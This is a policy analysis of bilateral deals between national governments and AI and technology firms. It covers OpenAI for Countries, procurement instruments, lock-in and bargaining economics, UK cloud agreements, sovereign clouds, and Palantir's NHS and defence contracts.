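# Bilateral deals between national governments and frontier AI developers

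## What governments and AI developers agree to, and in what form

Since 2024, national governments have signed agreements directly with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some are a few pages of shared intentions. Others bring a chatbot into a country's secondary schools, prepare for a data centre, or let a government laboratory test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each deal is formally between a state and a company, but the developer's home state often matters too, because its law governs the company and it can order the company to stop supplying a model. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the home state is the United States. A government that uses a model made under another state's jurisdiction is a client state.

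Much of this activity takes place under one programme, OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its American data-centre venture with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with building domestic data centres, a ChatGPT customised for their citizens, continued work on the security of its models, and a national start-up fund. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes customisation as adapting to local languages and accents, local law and cultural norms.

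In return, partner countries would put local capital into the start-up fund alongside OpenAI's and invest in the wider Stargate project, which OpenAI openly described as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, the company would work closely with the US government, which holds export-control powers, to decide where its technology could go. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* more bluntly described the arrangement as cooperation under American leadership, with Europe paying in but not deciding. The US government's role has since become more formal. Chile joined in November 2026 with support from the American SI Exports Program, a US Commerce Department scheme in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner".

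The programme focused on data centres at launch but soon expanded. In January 2026 George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now runs it, announced new work on education, health, skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presents these as options from which each government can choose.

The number of countries that have joined depends on what counts as joining. In December 2025, Euronews (2025) reported a claim by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, that the programme had already worked with more than 50 countries. A month later, RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* put the number that had signed up at eleven. Malta and Singapore announced their deals in May 2026 and Chile followed in November. Adding these three to RTÉ's eleven gives fourteen, but that total is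 rough because RTÉ did not list its eleven, and one of the eight founding partners in the education branch, Italy's CRUI, is an association of university rectors rather than a government.

### Five kinds of agreement

These announcements call nearly every arrangement a "partnership", which obscures important legal differences. The table lists the five instruments that recur and gives the usual legal position in countries with European- or American-style procurement law, though details vary by country.

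| Instrument | Who usually signs | Does it bind? | Tender rules | Publication | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Minister or head of government; company executive | Usually not | No, because the state buys nothing | No general duty | No vote |
| Purchase contract | Ministry or purchasing agency; company or reseller | Yes | Yes, above a value threshold | Award notice, sometimes the contract with prices removed | Only through the budget |
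| National licence | Ministry or public agency; company | Yes, for a fixed term | Yes if the state pays, doubtful if the licence is free | As for a purchase, if the state pays | Only through the budget |
| Infrastructure agreement | Developer, builders and investors, sometimes a state-owned firm | The commercial contracts do; the government's part may not | Often not, if private money pays | Planning and environmental files | Only for new laws, guarantees or tax relief |
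| Testing agreement | Safety institute or similar body; company | Mostly voluntary, though confidentiality terms may bind | No | Often just a press notice | No vote |

The column on parliament is mostly empty because legislatures ratify treaties, and a deal with a company is not a treaty, even if it resembles foreign policy. A treaty is an agreement between states or international organisations.

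Memoranda of understanding (MOUs) vary in who takes part and whether they include money. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, signed one alongside ministers, and OpenAI named two private bodies, the Onassis Foundation and the start-up network Endeavor Greece, as further partners. Singapore's came with a commitment from OpenAI of more than S$300 million, according to MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry. Chile's includes no money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reported that the two sides would settle the details later, including what each provides.

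A purchase contract is the most familiar instrument and the one governed by the most law, though its terms can be unusual in this market. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer, announced a multi-year agreement under which agencies pay no licence fee for a product that normally costs $15 per user per month, and pay half price for usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments.

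Tender rules are harder to apply when a developer supplies its product free or nearly free. EU procurement law covers contracts "for pecuniary interest", roughly those in which the public body gives something of value in return. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice heard a Slovenian case about a company that had bid zero euros to supply access to a legal information system. The court held that a contract under which the authority owes nothing in return falls outside the definition, and that the references and market access a supplier might gain from it are too uncertain to count as payment. Those benefits are a good part of why an AI developer would give its product to a government for nothing. Under a national licence, a state secures access for a whole population or school system. The broadest example is Malta's offer of a year of ChatGPT Plus to citizens who finish a course. Whether such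 a licence needs a tender therefore depends on who pays.

Infrastructure agreements have the most signatories and involve the most construction. The first under OpenAI's programme was Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. There and in Norway, according to RTÉ, other companies build the data centres with OpenAI, which becomes the first customer. Testing agreements are small and technical, and usually involve no purchase. The state's signatory is typically a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but other public laboratories sign too. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 agreement to test advanced systems, find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards.

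Actual deals mix these forms. The British memorandum with OpenAI is a statement of intent, but it also covers testing, through a scheme for sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, on government services, energy, investment and education, and launched a pilot in which AI helps with regulatory checks on food imports. Officials keep the final decision in the pilot, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

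### What a non-binding text can do

No court will enforce the memoranda, and either side can withdraw without legal penalty. Some will probably produce no results.

24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica* reported that a joint committee will meet every month to review progress, and will measure success by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. Officials will also get practical training. These terms don't oblige Chile's science ministry to buy anything, but they give OpenAI a monthly opportunity to discuss with the ministry which public problems AI might solve. Rivals without a memorandum have no such regular meeting. If the ministry later writes a tender specification, the people writing it will have learned what AI can do largely from OpenAI's products.

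Training creates dependence more slowly, but probably more deeply. Kazakhstan has a national deployment of ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 84,000 educators there had completed AI-readiness training, and that 44,000 active ones sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. These are the company's own figures and they measure activity rather than learning, but activity is what matters for dependence. Teachers build up lesson plans, saved prompts and habits around one product, and a future minister who wants a different one has to retrain them.

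A pilot can also limit competition for the contract that follows. EU law lets a public buyer skip competition when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the job. It also lets the buyer order additional supplies from the original supplier when switching would cause incompatibility or disproportionate technical difficulties. The buyer may not use the technical-reasons exception if it narrowed the requirements artificially, but a successful pilot can create such reasons without anyone rigging a specification. By the time the contract is large enough for a tender, the pilot's supplier may be the only one whose product already works with the ministry's files.

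For Chile this is still a prediction, since the memorandum is less than three weeks old. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, raises a broader version of the worry. It warns that the hurry to modernise the state gives a corporation outsized influence over capacities and priorities that public decisions ought to shape, though it does not object to the use of OpenAI's tools as such. A defender of the memorandum could fairly answer that ministries have always learned from vendors, and that a non-binding start is easier to abandon than a five-year contract, although that advantage lasts only as long as abandoning it remains easy.

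### Four questions to ask of a deal

The same four questions apply to every case that follows, from a school licence to a military contract.

Transparency means that the public can see a deal's text, price, data terms, and any results. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes two obstacles to it. Citizens may be unable to see how a model stores and processes personal data even when the government built the system itself, and when the government buys from a private provider, the contract is a further obstacle.

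A customer is locked in when switching suppliers would cost more than staying, even though a better or cheaper supplier is available.

Bargaining power concerns which side needs the deal more, and it depends largely on what each side can fall back on without one, known as its outside option.

Public accountability concerns who answers when a deployed model does harm or is withdrawn. If a model gives a benefits office bad advice, a claimant needs to know whether to complain to the office, the minister or the company, and whether any of them has a duty to reply. Accountability is harder to establish when a model is withdrawn, because the decision may come from the government of the developer's home country, whose officials answer to a different electorate.

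### The price of leaving

Lock-in lets a government's current supplier charge more than a rival. Suppose that moving to the rival would cost the government a one-off sum S, including retraining, rebuilding software, transferring data and running two systems at once for a few months. If there are n users, the government is planning T years ahead, and the rival charges r per user per year, leaving costs nTr + S. If the current supplier charges p, staying costs nTp. A government that finds the two products equally good and cares only about cost will stay as long as nTp is no more than nTr + S. The current supplier can therefore charge up to about S/(nT) more per user per year than the rival before the government has a reason to leave.

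In this example with invented numbers, a ministry has 50,000 staff using one company's assistant and plans three years ahead. Switching would cost €5 million for retraining, €5 million for rebuilding the software around the assistant, and €2 million for moving data while running both systems, so S is €12 million. S/(nT) is then €12 million divided by 150,000 user-years, or €80 per user per year. If a rival offers the same service for €180 per user per year, the incumbent can charge up to €260 and keep the customer. At €260, the ministry would pay the incumbent €12 million more over three years than it would pay the rival, which equals the cost of switching.

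A free introductory year could therefore cost the ministry more than it saves. The year is worth €9 million at the rival's price, but the incumbent could then collect up to €12 million above the market rate over the next three years. A ministry that expects this can ask for a cap on the renewal price before it accepts the free year, when switching would not yet mean retraining staff or rebuilding systems.

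The formula is rough. It leaves out interest and assumes that the rival won't offer to pay part of the switching cost, though suppliers eager for a government client sometimes do. It also treats S as fixed, when S grows with use. A ministry whose staff only type questions into a browser could probably change chatbots in weeks. Switching would cost the same ministry far more once it has software agents working through its case files, with permissions, audit logs and forms all fitted to one company's system.

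### Who needs whom

The company can get at most €80, and how much of that it gets depends on bargaining. Economists have a standard formula for this. Let V be the total value of a deal to both sides, g the government's outside option and c the company's. The joint gain from agreeing is V − g − c. Each side gets its outside option plus a share of that gain, so if the government's share is a, it ends up with g + a(V − g − c), and the company with c + (1 − a)(V − g − c). The share a depends on things like patience, skill and how much a minister needs a deal to announce.

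In another invented example, V is 100, g is 30, c is 20, and the two sides split the gain evenly. The joint gain is 50, so the government ends up with 55 and the company with 45. If the government's outside option then falls to 10, perhaps because its staff have forgotten how to work without the system, the deal is still worth 100, but the government gets 45 and the company 55.

Lock-in has this effect. Once the ministry in the earlier example depends on its supplier, its outside option is worse by S, and under the formula it loses (1 − a) times S. With an even split, the loss is €6 million, or €40 per user per year instead of €80.

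Companies also have outside options, and they publicise them. In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project in north-east England, saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Osborne, in Toronto five months later, praised the Canadian prime minister's plans for AI and said the company was looking at data-centre partnerships there. The article adds that industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The prospect of investment going to Canada can put pressure on the British government even if Canada has not signed a deal.

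A client state can turn to another American developer, to a Chinese one, or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep running without the developer's permission. How much each alternative helps depends on the threat. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic can protect a government from a price rise but does little against a US export ban, because both companies are American. Of these alternatives, only an open-weight model already running on the government's own machines can't simply be switched off from abroad.

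Bargaining power also shifts over time. The classic theory of this shift, based on mining and oil, is the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it can take its money to another country, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it, and the host can raise taxes, demand a stake or take the whole thing. Chile, for example, acquired majority stakes in its American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

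With AI software, the government may bear the sunk costs instead of the company. The developer trains its model at home and can serve another country from data centres it already has. What it spends on that country (some localisation, a sales team, a training course) is small next to the cost of the model. Meanwhile, the government retrains its teachers and rebuilds its procedures, and it can't move any of that work to another supplier for free. The developer or its home state can also end access remotely. The government's bargaining position is therefore strongest just before it signs and weakens with each year of use, the reverse of the pattern Vernon described.

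Data centres complicate this because they are about as hard to move as copper mines, so a host state could in principle tax, regulate or seize them. But where OpenAI is a customer and others built the data centre, much of the capital at risk belongs to someone else, and seizing the building would not give the state a right to next year's model or to replacement chips. The launch terms of OpenAI for Countries could weaken the partner country's position further, because its investment in the wider Stargate project may be made in the United States. The partner would then be the foreign investor, and Vernon's original argument implies that it would lose bargaining power once its money was committed.

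## Sovereign cloud contracts

Most governments first came to depend on American technology companies at this scale through cloud computing, renting storage and processing power in the companies' data centres. Britain negotiated discounts with the largest American providers. France and Germany also backed "sovereign clouds", whose suppliers promise that data and operations stay under the customer state's control, although several of these clouds run American software.

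### Discounts for a promise to spend

The Crown Commercial Service (now the Government Commercial Agency), the British state's central buyer, negotiates a memorandum that sets a discount by treating the whole public sector as one customer. Each department, council or hospital then signs its own purchase contract to get the discount. Amazon Web Services (AWS) signed one such memorandum, the One Government Value Agreement (OGVA), in 2020. Civil Service World's *Unwrapping government’s £300m Amazon package* lists six earlier memoranda, including ones with Google and Microsoft.

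To get the discount, public bodies commit to a minimum spend. The housing ministry's AWS contract for 2021 to 2024 (*G-Cloud 12 Call-Off Contract*, on the government's Contracts Finder site) committed it to spending at least $39,485 a year in return for at least 18% off AWS's list prices. If the ministry spent less in any year, it had to pay AWS the difference. If it had been spending exactly the minimum and had moved $9,000 of work to a rival charging $6,000, it would still have owed AWS the full $39,485, so its total bill would have risen by $6,000.

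The ministry could end the contract without giving a reason, on no more than 30 days' notice. It would then owe either the unspent part of its three-year commitment or the total discount it had received, whichever was smaller. For example, if it had spent $50,000 at an 18% discount, leaving $68,455 of the commitment unspent, it would owe the discount of about $11,000. Overspending by other public bodies could offset the bill, except in the last three months.

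The discount could also rise above 18% as those other bodies' combined spending grew, and fall back towards 18% if some of them left, so one department's exit could raise prices for the rest. Some newer terms also reward growth. Jisc's *AWS OGVA Pricing Document* (2026), from a non-profit that resells AWS services, ties the discount to a minimum growth in consumption as well as to committed spending, which is a problem for a public body trying to cut its cloud bill.

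The headline discount also overstates the saving. The housing ministry had to buy AWS support at 10% of its pre-discount usage bill, so services with a list price of $100 cost it $92 rather than $82. The Cabinet Office's *AWS hosting recharge policies (FY 2026 to 2027)* gives the discount under the second OGVA as 22%, but Cabinet Office teams save about 8% after paying for support, shared infrastructure and the department's 5% service fee.

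Neither side disclosed the discount when they announced the first OGVA, according to Civil Service World. The housing ministry's contract bound both parties to keep the existence of its discount addendum secret, but the addendum is on a public website. The government renewed the scheme in 2023 without a press release, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly renews public sector preferential pricing agreement with AWS*. By then at least 15 public bodies had signed contracts worth £317.2 million under it. The Home Office replaced a £120 million contract with one worth £450 million over three years.

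Microsoft's current memorandum, the Strategic Partnership Arrangement 2024, runs from November 2024 to October 2029. Crown Commercial Service's *Webinar* states that it is "not a route to market", so a public body still needs a lawful procurement before it can use the discounts. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the public sector had spent about £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences through resellers in the previous financial year. The answer, as published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), attributed all of this spending to the arrangement, which had been in force for only five months of that year. A later version on the same site omits that attribution. In both versions, the minister said the Cabinet Office did not hold full figures for government spending with Microsoft.

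Google's July 2025 arrangement was looser. Ministers presented it as a way to escape "ball and chain" contracts with older suppliers, and Google offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. They announced no discount rate.

A government that doesn't know how much it spends with a supplier will struggle to bargain as a single customer. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the government's discount deals with big tech suppliers do not make full use of the public sector's collective buying power, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers*.

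### Why so few customers leave

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025. It examined market shares, capacity, new customers and switching, and compared the largest providers' profits with their cost of capital. It also compared what Microsoft charges its own cloud customers for software with what Microsoft charges rival cloud providers that offer the same products.

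According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Many customers praised the quality of the services, so satisfaction alone could account for the low switching rate. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which is harder to explain if customers can easily leave. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

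The CMA found several causes of lock-in. Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out, and these fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, so a customer may have to rebuild software and retrain staff to switch providers.

Microsoft's licensing is another obstacle. Many organisations can't or won't give up Windows Server or Microsoft's database software. For some of these products, Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more than it charges some of its own cloud customers, which makes the rival clouds look expensive.

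The CMA did not object to committed-spend discounts in their current form, because rivals can profitably compete against them. The housing ministry's terms fit that finding, since having to repay $11,000 is unlikely to keep a department with AWS. But the CMA was judging harm to competition, not whether any particular ministry had a good deal.

The CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that its board prioritise investigations into whether Microsoft and AWS had "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules. Both companies rejected the inquiry's decision, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary changes instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that both companies agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days when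 a British customer switches, even if it moves only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses side by side, and to connect their data centres directly.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. His criticism is probably too harsh about egress fees, because Microsoft and Amazon both promised to write the new terms into contracts. It is fairer about the cost of rebuilding software, where the CMA asked for further steps.

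The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it opened a formal investigation into the company's business software. In October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in that market. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

### American software, local operators

Lower exit costs don't prevent a foreign government from obtaining data. The housing ministry's contract allowed AWS to disclose the ministry's data where the law or "a binding order of a governmental body" required it. The clause did not limit such orders to British ones. AWS had to notify the ministry unless the law or the order forbade it.

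France and Germany have tried to make American cloud services more sovereign by having domestic companies run them. The French firms Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud and office software. S3NS, which the defence and electronics group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud. In Germany, the software company SAP created Delos to run Microsoft's products for public authorities. France's cybersecurity agency certifies services under a standard called SecNumCloud, which caps non-European shareholders at 24% individually and 39% together. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025.

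Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use a warrant or similar order to demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. An American prosecutor could use such an order to demand a French ministry's files from Microsoft's ordinary cloud, even if they were stored in Paris, because Microsoft runs the servers. The ministry can encrypt its files with keys that Microsoft doesn't hold, but many cloud services have to read data to process it.

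Local operation protects best against an American prosecutor's demand for files. Bleu is a French company that employs the administrators and controls access to the files it holds, so Microsoft should have nothing to hand over. The prosecutor could still ask the French authorities for help, or try to show that Bleu does enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction.

Updates are a weaker point. Microsoft or Google writes the code, and the local operator tests it in isolation before installing it. This prevents the American company from changing the system suddenly and gives the operator a chance to notice an update that sends data abroad. But a modern cloud has far too much code for a local team to read line by line, and the team can't delay updates for long because many of them fix security holes that attackers already know about.

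Local operation helps least if Washington uses sanctions or export controls to stop the American company from supplying the software. The servers would keep running because the local operator controls them, but security fixes and expert support would stop, and the platform would probably become unsafe within months.

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would challenge in court any order to suspend its European services. He also said it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, which European partners would have the legal right to use if Microsoft lost the case. The backup could keep services running for a while, but it's hard to say how long, because the partners might not have the thousands of engineers who understand the code.

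Using a local operator also does not end a ministry's dependence on Microsoft. Moving from Microsoft's own cloud to Bleu is fairly easy because the ministry keeps its file formats, software and staff skills. But keeping them also leaves the ministry no closer to giving up Microsoft's products, and Microsoft still sets the terms on which Bleu gets those products.

### Two tests in 2025

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens that public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft would never go to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux said no, but added that this had never happened. Microsoft says it checks every demand for data, contests those without a sound legal basis and tries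 to send the authorities to the customer instead, but must comply if the demand is valid.

The answer caused a stir, although it described American law accurately and matched what AWS had put in the British housing ministry's contract four years earlier. It also concerned data that Microsoft holds, so it supports the case for services like Bleu. Carniaux's assurance about the past carries some weight because he gave it under oath. But American authorities can attach secrecy orders to their demands, so an executive in Paris might not know about every demand.

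The other test concerned access rather than data. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. These sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person listed. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

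Microsoft disputed the common understanding of this. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It later described the disconnection as a decision made in consultation with the court. The versions of events agree that the official lost a Microsoft account, and differ mainly on who made that decision.

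In June the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges. Microsoft, which had changed its policies in the meantime, said their accounts stayed open. This may not reassure a government customer much, since the different outcome seems to have come from Microsoft's policy rather than from any right the court had. Later that year the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

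A local operator would have made Khan's account harder to close, because no Microsoft employee would have controlled it. But it would still have been unclear whether Microsoft could lawfully keep supplying software to an operator that served a sanctioned person.

### What carries over to AI models

AI developers can easily offer committed-spend discounts, and US agencies already buy discounted AI licences. Egress fees matter much less. A simple application sends text to a model and gets text back, so a ministry can often connect it to another company's model without moving years of records. Most of the work is rewriting prompts and testing the results. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching clouds easier too, "at least to a degree".

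The surrounding software may be a bigger obstacle to switching than the model. Some of Microsoft's rivals told the CMA that they face limits on integrating their products with Microsoft's business software. If a competing assistant can't work properly with a ministry's documents and email, the ministry gains little from being able to swap models.

An updated database should still return the same record for the same query, but a new version of a model may answer the same question differently. If a benefits office spends six months checking a model's advice and the developer then retires that model, the office has to repeat much of the work, even if it stays with the same company. Developers usually announce retirements in advance, but models can also become unavailable suddenly, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models did in June 2026.

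Local operation could protect an AI model against this better than it protects a cloud platform, if the operator has a copy of the model's trained parameters and the right to keep using it. The software around the model would still need security fixes, but the parameters would not, and the model would keep working as before, though newer models would overtake it. Developers have a strong reason to refuse to provide a copy, since a leak would give away their most valuable product. SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos. How much independence this gives Germany depends on whether Delos could legally and technically keep a model running if OpenAI or the US government wanted it switched off.

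## Palantir's contracts with the British state

Palantir is an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data. It does not train frontier AI models, but it has worked for the British state longer than the AI developers have, and several of its contracts have already come up for renewal. In March 2020 it began work on the National Health Service's pandemic data for £1. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that by October 2026 the government had spent or agreed to spend at least £992 million with the company.

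### From £1 to £23 million

In the first weeks of the pandemic, NHS managers needed daily figures on beds, ventilators and staff from hospitals whose computer systems did not connect. The NHS brought in Palantir and other technology companies to build a shared Covid-19 Datastore. The MP Calum Miller recalled in a Commons debate that Palantir accepted £1 for a trial (Hansard, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

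The NHS held no open competition for the £1 contract. Procurement law lets a public body buy directly in an extreme emergency, and £1 is far below the value at which a tender becomes compulsory. Speed was a good reason to skip a tender in March 2020, because running one could have taken longer than the first wave of infections. It was a weaker reason by December, when the NHS signed a two-year contract worth about £23 million, again without an open competition.

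The NHS released the £1 contract in June 2020, after the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue. In early 2021 they sued over the December contract, arguing that the government should have consulted the public before turning an emergency arrangement into a longer one. The government conceded and promised not to extend Palantir's datastore work beyond the pandemic without consultation. Foxglove still counts this as a successful challenge to "secret deals" (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). The case ended without a ruling on whether the contract was lawful.

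Another MP, Dawn Butler, told the Commons that the £1 deal was "always a trap" to get Palantir in where nobody else could go. Palantir's intentions are hard to prove, but for a small outlay it gained a large advantage over competitors, because its engineers learned how NHS data worked and NHS analysts learned to use its software. AI developers have since offered American federal agencies licences for $1.

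### An open tender with an incumbent in it

NHS England held a competition to supply its permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. Its *Contract explainer* describes an open tender in which any eligible supplier could bid and several assessors scored the bids. In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. The platform sits on top of a hospital's existing databases and lets staff use them together, for example to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. The contract began in March 2024 and is worth up to £330 million over seven years.

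Palantir went from a £1 contract to a £330 million one, but other companies also bid for the larger contract. They were competing against a supplier with more than three years' experience of NHS data, and it is hard to say how much that experience helped Palantir. A rival with a better product could still have looked riskier to the assessors.

The health department published the contract in 2023 with most of its pages blanked out, according to *WIN* (2026) by the campaign group Good Law Project. The group says its legal action forced ministers to disclose more. The redactions matter because NHS England cites safeguards in the contract, and outsiders can't judge them from a summary.

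The safeguards are fairly strong on paper. Palantir is not allowed to sell NHS data or train an AI model on it. Hospitals can export their data at any time, and their patient record systems remain separate from the platform. NHS England owns the components that NHS staff build and the "Canonical Data Model", a common scheme for describing what the data means.

Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product on which the platform runs. A hospital that leaves could take its records and the data model with it, but it would have to rebuild or replace the applications that run on Foundry, such as scheduling tools, and staff used to the old ones would have to adjust. NHS England has trained its own engineers and invited other companies to supply applications. This should reduce dependence on Palantir's staff, but it does less to reduce dependence on Foundry if the new applications need Foundry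 too.

### Whether the platform works

In June 2026 the health minister Preet Kaur Gill answered a parliamentary question about which performance measures would inform the decision on renewal. She said that more than 100,000 additional patients had undergone procedures since March 2024, partly because of the platform (Gill 2026, *NHS*).

A figure like this is difficult to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a month before it installs the software and 1,050 afterwards. If similar hospitals without the software go from 1,000 to 1,040 over the same period, the software explains at most about 10 of the extra 50. The same problem affects one of the critics' best-known findings, Foxglove's report that a third of trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) using the tools were performing fewer operations than before. A strike or a closed ward could cause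 such a drop regardless of the software's effect.

The Health Foundation, an independent charity, examined OPTICA, a tool on the platform that helps staff arrange for patients to leave hospital. The charity found no evidence of measurable improvement in discharges at the trusts using the tool, as the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, noted in its reply to the charity. The charity said this contrasted sharply with the benefits claimed on NHS England's website. This finding is better evidence than a raw count of operations, but it covers only one tool, and the platform has others for waiting lists and operating theatres.

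The Office for Statistics Regulation had received complaints about how NHS England presented its figures. Its *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* records public concern about a new caveat, on NHS England's methods page, about how far the platform had caused changes in performance. According to Good Law Project, in November a health minister was still using a figure that the regulator had criticised as misleading.

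NHS use of the system is also uneven. The contract funds up to 240 NHS organisations, but Good Law Project reports that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had not used it. The Treasury's project assessors rated the programme "green" in July 2025, meaning it was on track, but the rating does not show whether patients were better off.

Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, and NHS England has agreed to invite the Health Foundation to contribute, according to a letter from the Health Foundation (2026). The final report is due in 2029, the year the contract ends, so the fullest evidence will come too late to inform the decision on whether to renew it, and probably too late to inform the choice of a successor.

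### The 2027 break clause

NHS England had committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. The "break clause" politicians referred to was the option not to extend in March 2027. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026), explains that NHS England had to tell the supplier by December 2026 if it was not extending.

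Two parliamentary committees wanted the NHS contract to end. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged ministers to use the exit clause and either build a replacement within the NHS or find a British supplier. The committee argued that other companies could provide similar software and that lock-in was not inevitable.

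Public trust had also suffered. In June NHS England admitted giving the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient data, wrong information about access to the platform. Digital Health reported in *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) that Gill apologised to the Commons health committee and said the mistake was in the documents, not in the access controls. On this narrow point accountability worked as it should, because a minister answered to elected members. More than 60,000 people had nonetheless opted out of medical research over privacy concerns by September, according to Good Law Project.

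Ministers reviewing the contract concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported that a tender for a new contract would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the new system should not be locked into any single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid.

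The contract now ends in March 2029. An 18-month tender that begins in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, leaving only about two months to move hospitals to a replacement system, unless the 18 months include the move. If the tender begins in November 2027, it would finish in May 2029, after the contract ends. The original terms allow two further one-year extensions, to March 2031, and a late tender would make it tempting to use them.

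The government also expects every NHS provider to join the platform and start using its core products by 2028/29, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That financial year ends in the same month as Palantir's contract, so if hospitals comply, the cost of switching will peak just as the NHS is supposed to switch. NHS England could reduce the problem by putting the new work into components that run elsewhere, and its stated preference for open standards suggests it may try. Palantir has two more years to make itself useful, and Hegarty reports that its chief lobbyist told MPs it would use that time to position itself better for future contracts.

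### A partnership, then a purchase

The Ministry of Defence's dependence on Palantir is better documented, because the ministry gave it as a reason for buying more. Its earlier agreement with Palantir ran for three years from December 2022 and cost £75 million, according to the ministry's notice, *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). The notice appeared in April 2023, more than four months after the agreement began.

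On 18 September 2025 the defence secretary, John Healey, signed a "strategic partnership" with Palantir. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* promised up to £1.5 billion of investment by the company, up to 350 jobs, a European defence headquarters in London and mentoring for small British firms. The partnership would also identify "opportunities with UK Defence" worth up to £750 million over five years. Palantir's chief executive described this sum as investment too, but it is probably the value of work the ministry might pay for.

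The defence minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer, *Ministry of Defence* (Pollard, 2026), that the partnership was non-binding and committed the department to no programme or spending. Palantir's promise to invest is probably no easier to enforce. Some promises may be more enforceable, since the later purchase contract obliges Palantir to meet commitments on "high quality jobs" and other social goals. The ministry is to report on these commitments every three months.

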